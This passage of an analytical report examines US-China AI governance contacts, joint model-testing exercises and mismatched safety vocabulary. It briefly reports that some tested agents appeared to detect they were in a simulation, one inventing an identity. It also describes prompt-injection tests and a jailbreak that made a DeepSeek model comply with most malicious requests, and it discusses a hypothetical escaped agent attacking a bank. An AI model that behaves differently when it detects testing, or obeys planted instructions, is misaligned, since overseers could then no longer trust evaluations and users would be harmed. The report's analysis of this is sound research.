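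The first session took place in New York in September, during trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade with the United States. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI session in one sentence, which Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) repeats without naming participants or topics. Trade negotiators handled these talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had handled the ones in Geneva.

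Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, from 23 to 25 September. The two presidents agreed on the incident channel and on a regular dialogue about AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations depend less on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That may be the intention, but Trump and Xi still had to approve each step.

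On 10 November Bessent told a private committee in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

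The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general appeal to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Lima statement is better documented because both governments published it.

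It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and by early December neither seems to have said that a session took place. China's commerce ministry had announced the September session within days, so the silence is some evidence that the November session didn't happen. But officials may have met privately, or counted the Shenzhen summit as the next round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

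In two and a half years, the two governments have held one known meeting devoted to AI and one session attached to trade talks. Bessent expects them to exchange testing methods, but there is no public sign that their specialists have worked together yet.

### Who meets unofficially

The longest-running unofficial contact is a Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Sun and Xiao Qian both work. It began in October 2019. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026, while China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, counts 12. The rounds bring together nearly 40 experts, including scholars and former officials. Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Australian charity Minderoo Foundation, fund them.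 The participants have published reports on the discussions and a glossary of AI terms.

AI scientists have their own series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit. They have met five times since October 2023, first at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, attended the Shanghai meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers. The break-in at Hugging Face two years later came at least close to crossing the red line on cyberattacks.

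Foundations that want to make AI safer, such as Open Philanthropy, provide most of the money for talks like these. The series is less of a link between the United States and China than it may look, because none of the five meetings took place in the United States and Bengio, its best-known Western participant, is Canadian.

Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, works with both sides. Its founder, Brian Tse, was once affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Concordia has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, including one on how scientists could assess AI risks internationally. It also ran the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025.

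China's AI Safety and Development Association is harder to classify. Researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched it in February 2025, and it serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie researchers cited by China Focus call it a "loose coalition", which suggests that it can't speak for the state. But because its members include two agencies with direct government ties, Americans who meet with members can't assume they speak only for themselves.

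Singapore's government brought a wider group together at a conference in April 2025. This led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China. The list covers assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use. Rivals can sign such a list easily because it commits them only to agreeing that the questions are important.

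Company staff have also met, more quietly than the other groups. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023, with the knowledge of officials in Washington and Beijing. Company staff would be useful in a case like the bank attack because they can read an agent's logs. Most participants in the other dialogues are professors, policy researchers or former officials, who might know whom to call, but few of them could tell what an escaped agent was doing.

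### Did the unofficial talks feed the official ones?

Someone who attended the unofficial talks could later have joined a government delegation, but most known moves have been from government to the unofficial talks. Fu Ying, who founded the Tsinghua centre, had been a vice foreign minister. Among the Americans in the Brookings dialogue, Ryan Hass had worked on China at the National Security Council under Barack Obama, and Colin Kahl had been head of policy at the Pentagon under Biden. Such people can explain how their governments think and may still know whom to call. The China Focus essay's best example of a move into government is Jade Leung, who went from the Oxford centre to OpenAI and then to Britain's AI Security Institute. She took ideas from research into an official post, but not in the United States or China.

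Neither government has named its participants in the New York session, so some people from the unofficial talks may have attended. It seems unlikely that many did, because the officials in charge came from finance and trade.

Some private Americans have direct access to Chinese leaders. On 23 October 2026, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed AI with the columnist Thomas Friedman and John Thornton, a financier after whom Brookings named its China centre. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang called for jointly discussing global rules and standards, and that the visitors hoped for more cooperation. The two Americans could have taken a message home, but there is no public evidence that they did.

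Little text from the unofficial dialogues seems to have reached official documents. The China Focus essay considers the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms, but finds no mechanism for getting the glossary's definitions into the US standards agency's work. The presidents' statements do not include the five red lines. The closest match is the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States had already made on its own. The unofficial talks may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing, where it was newer as a public commitment, but nobody has published evidence of this.

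The agenda is better evidence of influence. On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump's visit to Beijing began, Xiao published a list of narrow subjects the two countries could cooperate on. By early December the governments had taken up half of those subjects.

| Xiao's proposal | What the governments had done |
|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | Agreed in September to set up a channel |
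| Technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety | Bessent said in November that he expected them |
| Talks on terms and risk frameworks | Announced nothing |
| Joint or parallel exercises | Announced nothing |

The match is weak evidence, because officials would probably have thought of the first two items anyway. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, and governments have often proposed something similar when a new danger appeared. A more unusual idea would be stronger evidence. For example, Khrushchev could hardly have come up with the sealed seismic stations of 1962 without the Pugwash scientists. The agenda of the AI talks includes nothing that distinctive.

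Ideas from the dialogues probably reach the government more easily in China than in the United States. Chinese institutes work closer to the state, so a researcher who hears something useful from an American has a good chance of passing it to an official. But officials can also tell researchers what to propose, and Xiao's list may have reflected what the government already wanted. In Washington, according to the China Focus essay, the experts who attend these dialogues rarely mix with those who brief Congress on competition with China. Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors overlaps with concerns that Xiao and others had raised, but a treasury secretary could also learn of that risk from his own government's cybersecurity staff.

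### Why the unofficial contacts lasted

The China Focus essay argues that the research contacts survived because they did not depend on governments. Foundations paid for them and universities hosted them, so there was no government budget to cut when Trump took office. The essay contrasts them with climate cooperation, which relied on senior politicians and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term. It adds that both countries face the same technical risks from AI, and that no international body assesses those risks as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It also says that the researchers know each other through many institutions, so closing one dialogue would not end the contact.

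The comparison with climate is unfair because it sets official talks in one field against unofficial talks in the other. The official AI talks also stopped after 2024, while unofficial climate contacts survived Trump's first term. Jerry Brown, a former governor of California, started a climate institute with Tsinghua University in 2019. Private contacts may simply outlast official ones in most fields.

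The essay also claims that the AI contacts intensified under Trump, but there is much better evidence that they continued than that they grew. New bodies appeared, including the Chinese association and the Singapore conference, but the International Dialogues met three times in their first year and only twice more by the time of the essay.

Independence from governments can explain at most the American side's participation in the Brookings dialogue. Tsinghua is a state university, a former vice minister founded its centre, and Chinese academics need permission to attend many foreign meetings. Beijing could have ended the dialogue at any time, whoever was paying for it. It evidently wanted the dialogue to continue, or at least saw no reason to stop it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in September that China was willing to keep up exchanges on AI through the official dialogue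 "and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The contacts may instead have lasted because they mattered little to either government, which would fit the realist view. The essay concedes that the most substantive cooperation is happening where it has the least direct influence on policy. By contrast, both governments turned against contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists in 1999, when those contacts looked important enough to be dangerous.

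The events of 2026 partly test these explanations. The essay predicted that no official AI framework would follow soon, and perhaps none under Trump, but argued that the researchers' shared vocabulary and contacts would be ready if politics changed. Politics changed within months. As far as anyone outside the governments can tell, officials then gave the subject to their trade negotiators. The essay's argument would look much stronger if they had asked the Brookings and Tsinghua experts to help draft the agenda, or had adopted their glossary. But officials may have consulted the experts privately, and the dialogue is only a few months old.

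For now, the better explanation seems to be that Washington is indifferent to the contacts and Beijing permits them. If so, the contacts are less secure than their long survival suggests. Neither government has much to fear from a seminar on terminology, but officials who worry about espionage would pay far more attention if American and Chinese scientists began testing each other's best models.

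## What can joint model testing and standards work teach each side about the other?

American and Chinese government testers are not known to have tested an AI model together, so the best guide to how a joint test would work comes from countries on better terms. In November 2024, ten members set up a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

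The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records that every member except the United States took part in the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The same nine members ran the third, on AI agents. China does not belong to the network, and there is no sign that it took part in any of them.

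### A joint test from start to finish

The third exercise is the clearest example of how such work goes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institutes began by choosing which risks to test. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on hacking. Fraud was easy to agree on because criminals were already using AI to write phishing emails. Rivals might take longer to agree, but each would learn which dangers the other's specialists worry about, or at least which ones they want to appear worried about.

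The testers then agreed on tasks. They took most of them from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. Each language had 156 tasks, with simulated tools that the agent could use without affecting the real world. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but the agent came across a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A few tested carelessness, for example by asking the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

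The institutes then translated everything from English into eight languages, including Mandarin. The software was harder to translate than the tasks. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. That made it hard to tell how the agent would have behaved if the tool had worked.

Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, using a large closed model and a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download. The institutes did not name either model. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to let one side run all the tests, so the hacking tests are a better example for them. Britain, the EU and Australia each ran the same two models with the same basic settings, then varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random, but the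 choice of test set mattered most.

Chance also affected the results. On roughly half the tasks in the easier hacking set, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Two honest teams that each ran such a task once could easily get opposite results, and rivals might take the difference as evidence of cheating, as Washington did with Soviet nuclear yields. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove.

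In the tests for fraud and leaks, people from the institutes read each agent's steps and marked them as safe or unsafe without seeing the verdicts of two AI models scoring the same runs. The larger agent passed 46 percent of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. With 156 tasks per language, chance alone can move a result near 46 percent by about 8 points either way, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

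The better of the two AI judges disagreed with the human testers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a task that involved moving money from stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the testers. The testers also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent can safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some gave a verdict on nearly everything, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess.

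Rivals would probably learn most about each other by arguing over individual test runs. Beijing can see how a model did from its pass rate, but an argument over a single run would show how an American tester thinks about harm and whether that tester changes position when the evidence is against it. Sheehan expects talks between specialists to provide this kind of knowledge.

The institutes published their scores and methods without naming the models. Rivals might find it easier to take part on those terms, since no company would be embarrassed, but neither government would learn anything about a particular model from the published report. Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity while advising that such simulations be used responsibly, so it is unclear what it would have done in real use.

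In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into guidance. Its ten member governments are on friendly terms, and they took about twenty months to agree on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to score all models by the same criteria, but allows them to change the instructions from model to model to find out the most each can do. The guidance leaves out harder subjects, namely tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will turn to agents next.

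None of this is evidence that joint testing builds trust between rivals. The participants were already on good terms, and nobody measured whether they trusted each other more afterwards.

### Testing a rival's models alone

The US government already learns a good deal about Chinese models without China's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, can download many of the best ones because their makers publish the weights. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent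 of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These are useful facts, and a Chinese engineer could check some of them. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said American AI "dominates". Anyone in Beijing who suspected the test was advertising would have found support in the press release. CAISI's technical findings are more even-handed. Its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was mixed and gave the model some credit for resisting attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

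When only one side tests a model, its standing can remain in dispute, as happened with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, but interpreted DeepSeek's own benchmark scores as implying a gap of only about two months. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

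CAISI calculates the gap by estimating an ability, *θ*, for each model and a difficulty, *δ*, for each task. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI chooses the estimates that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five subjects. A different choice of subjects would give a different gap, because V4 Pro came within a few points of the leading American model in mathematics but scored 44 percent against 78 on a private software test that CAISI had built.

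CAISI tried to be fair by choosing its tests before seeing the results, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproducing one of the company's own scores to make sure it was running the model correctly. But DeepSeek can't check the private test, which makes the results harder for a rival to believe. CAISI can't hand the test over, because a company that has seen the questions can train its next model on them. The two sides could partly solve this by both testing the same downloadable model on new tasks that they wrote together, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment.

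Testing a rival's model without the rival's cooperation is at least fast. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment a week later. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They mention no Chinese participants.

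Test results can also depend on the language used. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A team that tested only in English would have missed this. Outsiders can find such differences in a released model if they know what to test for, but they can't find out how a company contains its agents or what its unreleased models can do.

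Beijing does not seem to have replied publicly to the test results, though it has replied to accusations and bans. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry rejected the claim that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by training it on the output of American models, a practice known as distillation, and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* describes this as the first direct government response to that accusation. In March 2025, after reports that the US Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from its staff's devices, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to politicising technology (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). Neither statement shows whether Chinese engineers thought the tests were fair.

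Beijing has less opportunity to do the same in return. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers can at most use them from outside, with the safeguards on. For the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI and its British partner had access to versions of the American models with the safeguards off. China would therefore gain more from joint testing than the United States, which may make Washington less keen on it.

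The obvious American partner for such work has a mandate that would worry Chinese institutes. By November 2026 CAISI had a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks as including assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. China's AI Safety and Development Association might still agree to work with the center, but would have reason to ask what the results were for.

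### Which work is safest to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of work by the harm that cooperation might do. Cooperation might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

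| Area | Advances AI abilities generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
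| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, though they don't advise against trying the latter two. They consider protocols the safest because the specialists only write down what everyone already knows. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The two sides can limit the check to facts they have agreed to reveal, but inspectors in a data centre might notice other things, such as its security equipment.

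Evaluations are riskier because testers have to draw out the best a model can do, and the techniques for this can also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple prompt and is now part of how some models work. Tests for hacking or biological weapons carry a further risk because the questions contain expert knowledge. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, can serve almost any purpose, including harmful ones.

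The ratings are the judgement of 22 specialists at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might rate the risks differently. Bucknall and colleagues also leave out the benefits, an important omission for this question. Writing down common knowledge is safe because neither side reveals anything, but for the same reason neither side learns much. A joint evaluation carries more risk and would tell each government more about the other. Helping to write a protocol is also weak evidence of good intentions, since a hostile state would lose nothing by it.

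If Bessent's exchange of testing methods goes ahead, the officials will have to make this trade-off. They could stick to mild subjects, such as how often a model gives false information. That would be a reasonable start, but it would do little to prepare anyone for an AI agent that hacks into banks.

### Drafting standards together

American and Chinese specialists already do the safest kind of joint work, which is writing technical standards. They do this in SC 42, a committee on AI run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee first met in Beijing in 2018. The American national standards body runs its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

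A new standard begins when a national body proposes one and enough others agree to supply experts. A working group then writes a draft. Its members are chosen by their national bodies but serve in a personal capacity, as the scientists at Pugwash did. The national bodies send in comments on the draft, often hundreds, and the group has to deal with each one. At the later stages every country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the active members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes around three years, and the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

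After several rounds of standards drafting, participants know which members of the other delegation can answer a technical objection and which only repeat their employer's position. They also have a text in which both delegations have had a chance to dispute every word. But drafting doesn't require either side to show the other its models, logs or mistakes. Many participants work on company products and compliance, so they may never have dealt with an AI agent that escaped its operators' control.

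Drafting standards also involves rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies tend to use international standards to advance their own interests. They mention that China used trade rules to hold foreign companies to telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had promoted, but they regard such misuse as the exception. The American aim of "dominance" suggests that Washington also sees the field as a place to advance its own interests.

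Little published evidence shows whether the committee's American and Chinese members keep in touch between meetings, or whether either government has ever asked one of them for help in a dispute. Claims that standards work builds useful contacts are based mostly on the fact that people meet.

### What would help on the night

On the night of the bank attack, Beijing would want to know how likely an American agent is to break out of a test by itself. If both sides had already measured this in the same way, the result would affect how probable an accident seemed before the two governments spoke. The joint exercises mostly tested whether agents would obey harmful instructions, handle data carelessly or solve hacking puzzles set by the testers, and have not measured the likelihood of a breakout. The network's guidance also leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way. An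 escaped agent might also be running on an unreleased model, as in the Hugging Face case, and a joint test of released models would not cover it.

Joint testing would be better at giving each side people to call in a crisis. The third exercise had about 70 named contributors, some of whom had spent weeks arguing over what agents had done and why. A Chinese tester with that experience could ask an American tester sensible questions about a log. However, the testers worked for government institutes and their partners, so the American would still need the company that held the log to share it.

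An agreed scale of severity would help officials decide whether to call. Lim and Kok describe the notification system proposed in September as covering AI incidents that threaten national security, but officials could argue for hours about whether a failure of card payments in several provinces qualifies. The nuclear industry has had a common seven-level scale since 1990. It lets governments quickly say how bad an accident is, but the first rating can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to level 5 a week after the earthquake and to level 7 a month after it.

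Washington and Beijing have announced no such scale for AI. They could write one without testing any models together, and this work would fall into the category that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest. The scale would not show whether the damage was deliberate. They would also have to agree on how to rate an agent that starts to do harm and then stops, the sort of case that divided the people and the AI judges in the third exercise.

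## Do American and Chinese experts mean the same things by AI safety terms?

A severity scale for AI incidents would have to exist in both Chinese and English, and even its title would be hard to translate. Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, while English-speaking specialists mostly use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for preventing attacks. If Beijing sent Washington a message about an AI *anquan* incident at a bank, translating it as "security incident" would suggest that Beijing believes it is under attack, and "safety incident" would suggest that it suspects an accident, when Beijing may not yet know the cause. In the other direction, "this is a safety problem, not a security problem" would contradict itself in Chinese if the translator used *anquan* both times.

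Chinese experts switch between "safety" and "security" when they translate *anquan*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual report from Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese centre in the Brookings dialogue, uses "safety" in the title of a Chinese government framework on AI but "security" in a passage on threats to world peace. The report's "safety guardrails" include blocking data leaks and malicious instructions, which many American engineers would call security work. In Washington, the choice of word has also become political. According to the China Focus essay, "safety" implies a danger both countries share, while "security" implies an advantage to be gained over the other.

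Chinese speakers can distinguish security from safety. Nuclear specialists use *anbao* for protection against theft and sabotage, and the nuclear security centre in Beijing has that word in its Chinese name. But the Chinese government used the less exact word *anquan* for the four Nuclear Security Summits that world leaders held between 2010 and 2016.

### Two names for one dialogue

In September 2026 the two governments used different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the State Council "in" November, but the two passages are otherwise nearly identical.

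According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, which President Trump prefers. But Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the next day that China "respects their choice of the term", which is not a promise to use it. According to Xinhua, the ministry was still referring to a dialogue on AI three days later.

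Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but specialists normally reserve it for systems far more capable than any human. A Chinese duty officer who knew only the specialists' meaning might read "SI incident" and conclude that an American company had built such a system and lost control of it, when an ordinary AI agent had broken into a bank. This is probably the least dangerous of the differences because everyone knows about it, and one line in the channel's instructions would resolve it.

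The word "incident" could cause more trouble because the two sides appear to agree on its meaning. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define it. The Chinese text uses *shijian*, which can mean either "incident" or "event".

### The parallel glossaries

The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had noticed this kind of problem years earlier. They decided that each team would write its own glossary of the same terms, so that each side could see what the other meant. A single definition would have been a compromise that might not have matched how either country's officials use the word.

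Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives American definitions of 26 terms, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) gives Chinese definitions of the same terms. The American team describes them as important for applying AI to international security and military affairs, and most are about weapons, command and machine learning. The 14 members of the Chinese working group included two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Both teams borrowed heavily from official sources, such as the Pentagon's dictionary and China's national standards, but the Americans stress that "in no case" are their definitions official.

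The two teams began discussing risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them. In January 2026 they added one more, "loss of control". This brought the American half to 36 terms.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | When and where a commander expects to make a key decision | The closest Chinese idea is decision-making, in which the commander weighs orders and circumstances and decides |
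| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying a target and carrying out a strike |

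The first entry is an ordinary phrase that could do real damage in a crisis if misunderstood. If an American officer writes that the president will reach a decision point at six in the morning, the officer means that the president has not decided and there is still time to talk. A Chinese officer who translates the phrase by its nearest equivalent may think the president will have chosen a course of action by then.

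The Chinese definition of loss of control is wider than the American one. Suppose an agent misunderstands its task and starts deleting files, and an engineer stops it within a minute. This meets the Chinese definition because the agent did not pursue the goal that people intended, but it probably doesn't meet the American one because people could still direct the agent. Tsinghua CISS also includes terrorists using a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which an American would call misuse. A Chinese warning about loss of control might therefore be about a person misusing a chatbot, and American engineers could waste hours looking for an escaped agent.

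The Tsinghua report, by the military lawyer Li Qiang, suggests that lawyers could apply to AI systems, by analogy, the two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as supporting it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If lawyers applied these tests to AI, an American engineer might say "we have lost control of the agent" to describe a fault, and a lawyer in Beijing might read it as a claim that the United States was not responsible.

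The American definition of catastrophic risk requires permanent harm to at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or the immediate loss of at least half its infrastructure or livable environment. Twenty percent is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China, so an event that permanently harmed 100 million people would qualify in the United States but not necessarily in China. The attack on the bank falls far below these thresholds. An American who told Beijing that the attack was "not catastrophic" could be using the glossary correctly and still sound callous.

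The American half also has no entry for "incident" or "agent", the two words the engineers would need most on the phone. The entry that comes closest to describing the bank attack is "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which covers cases where governments cannot tell whether an action was intentional. But it applies only to military systems, and the agent belonged to a company.

### Two nuclear precedents

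American and Chinese nuclear experts had already tried both ways of writing a glossary. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a Chinese group of arms control scientists published an English-Chinese nuclear security glossary with about a thousand terms. Readers can look up a term in either language and find its equivalent in the other. The scientists had been meeting for years and had seen how easily translation went wrong. They worked unofficially, like the Brookings and Tsinghua experts.

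In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published an official glossary of 227 nuclear terms, after several years of work led by China. Unlike the AI experts, they gave each term one agreed definition, in all their languages. They took much of the wording from existing treaties and IAEA documents. Critics complained that the five governments had avoided the ideas on which they disagreed most.

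| Glossary | Who wrote it | Approximate size | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China nuclear, 2008 | Scientists | 1,000 terms | Matching words in two languages |
| Five nuclear powers, 2015 | Governments | 227 terms | One agreed definition for each term |
| US–China AI, 2024–2026 | Private experts | 36 terms | Separate definitions of the same terms |

There is little evidence that either nuclear glossary changed what governments did. Scholars cite both, and the five governments later resumed work on theirs, so they presumably found the exercise useful. But nobody seems to have published an example of an official consulting either glossary in a crisis, or of one improving a negotiation. The 2015 glossary did not bring China into arms control talks, which had failed to start for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

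### Would shared words help on the night?

Misreading can matter a great deal when a decision is close. In the earlier calculation, a benign Washington sent a reassuring message 90 percent of the time and a hostile one 30 percent, a ratio of 3, and Beijing needed a ratio of at least 2 to hold back. Suppose Beijing misreads one message in five, whether or not the message is reassuring. It will then see reassurance 74 percent of the time if Washington is benign (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 38 percent if Washington is hostile (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). The ratio falls to 1.95, so Beijing retaliates. If a glossary cut the errors to one in ten, the ratio would be 2.4 and Beijing would hold back.

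These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. A glossary also can't help if Washington would send the same reassuring words even when it was hostile. In 1967 Kissinger's intermediaries took great care over the wording of his message, but Hanoi still rejected it because of the bombing.

Vague words have sometimes helped more than exact ones. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, China held the 24 Americans from the spy plane and demanded an apology. The American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without permission. The Chinese government translated this as *shenbiao qianyi*, which many Chinese people took as an apology, while American officials told the American public that they hadn't apologised. China released the crew, which would have been harder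 if the two governments had agreed on a definition of "sorry".

Engineers probably need exact terms for what an AI agent is doing and how to stop it, while diplomats may need looser terms for who was at fault. A glossary is worth having for the engineers' terms, but the AI glossary so far includes few of them.

### Who has adopted it

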